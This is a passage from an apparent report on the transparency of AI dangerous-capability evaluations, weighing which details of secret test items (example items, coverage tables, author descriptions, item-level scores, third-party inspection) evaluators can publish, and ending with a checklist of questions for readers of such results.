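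International guidance has a similar gap. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out how evaluators should build their own tests, interpret results and test safeguards by attacking them. Item authors have the most influence at these stages.

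NIST has begun work on some of this. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft, NIST AI 200-2, that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft, released in late November, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Comments are open until 22 February, so evaluators will not have final guidance on uplift before then.

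### Between full disclosure and secrecy

Evaluators keep test items secret because the items can be hazardous and could leak into training data. Publishing details of how testers got past a model's refusals could also help attackers do the same. But if everything stays secret, the company that benefits from a low score may be the only one able to check whether that score is valid.

Evaluators can choose among several options between publishing the whole set and publishing only an average.

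| What the evaluator provides | What readers can judge | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Example items, redacted where necessary | Whether the test requires recall, planning or practical skill | Whether the other items are similar |
| A coverage table | Which dangers and kinds of task the items cover, and in what numbers | Whether the items are well written |
| Authors' backgrounds | What the authors know and who employs them | How they chose what to write |
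| Scores for each item, without its text | How much results vary between items and authors | Why they vary |
| Inspection by a trusted third party | Whether an outsider found serious faults | The evidence behind that judgement |

Publishing a single example item carries little risk. Reed and colleagues argue that one item is much less likely than a whole benchmark to contaminate training data, and that an evaluator can remove the name of a pathogen without hiding what kind of task the item is. A randomly drawn example would be more informative than one the evaluator picks by hand, which may be the most impressive item. If a random example is too dangerous to print, the evaluator can publish a safer one and report how its difficulty compares with the other items, as STREAM recommends.

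A coverage table lists how many items address each part of the threat model. A table of a few lines would have resolved most of the questions about the 33-item test. Reporting scores for each part requires more care, because an attacker could use them to see where a model is most useful. An evaluator could publish the number of items for each part and share those scores only with a trusted third party.

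Few people may be qualified to write questions about dangerous pathogens, so a detailed description of one author could reveal who they are. Evaluators can instead describe the authors as a group, for example as eight virologists from five universities, two of whom also work for the model's developer. Readers could then judge the authors' likely interests without learning their names.

Publishing item-level scores without the item text is perhaps the most neglected option. The evaluator gives each item and author a code and lists how many times each model succeeded on each item. A test with eight authors who each wrote 20 items would need a table of 160 rows. Readers could use it to draw a stimulus plot, calculate a margin of error that includes differences between authors, or check whether a few items decide the ranking. The table would contain nothing a developer could train on and no instructions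 for an attacker, provided the codes did not reveal each item's subject.

The power-posing study shows the limit of this approach. Simonsohn could see from the results that something odd was happening, but could not find out what without the photographs. A third party with access to the items could start with those that gave the most extreme results and report whether their wording, subject or scoring explained those results. McCaslin and colleagues propose that companies give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in their reports. A useful statement would describe what the body inspected and what faults it found, since readers would learn very little from an assurance that it had seen the items.

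### Questions to ask about a published evaluation

A reader can often judge how far to trust a result by looking for answers to these questions. If the report does not answer them, the score may still be accurate for that item set, but it only weakly supports any wider claim.

- What range of situations does the conclusion cover, and how many items address each part of it?
- How many people wrote the items, who employs them, and which result would they prefer?
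- Did anyone choose or revise items after seeing how this model, or a related one, responded?
- How many items did the evaluators discard, and by what rule?
- Does the margin of error allow for differences between authors?
- Do a few items, or one author's items, account for most of the result?
- Who or what scored the responses, and did experts check those scores for this particular model?
- Did the evaluators set the threshold before the run?
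- Has anyone independent of the developer read the items, and what did they find?
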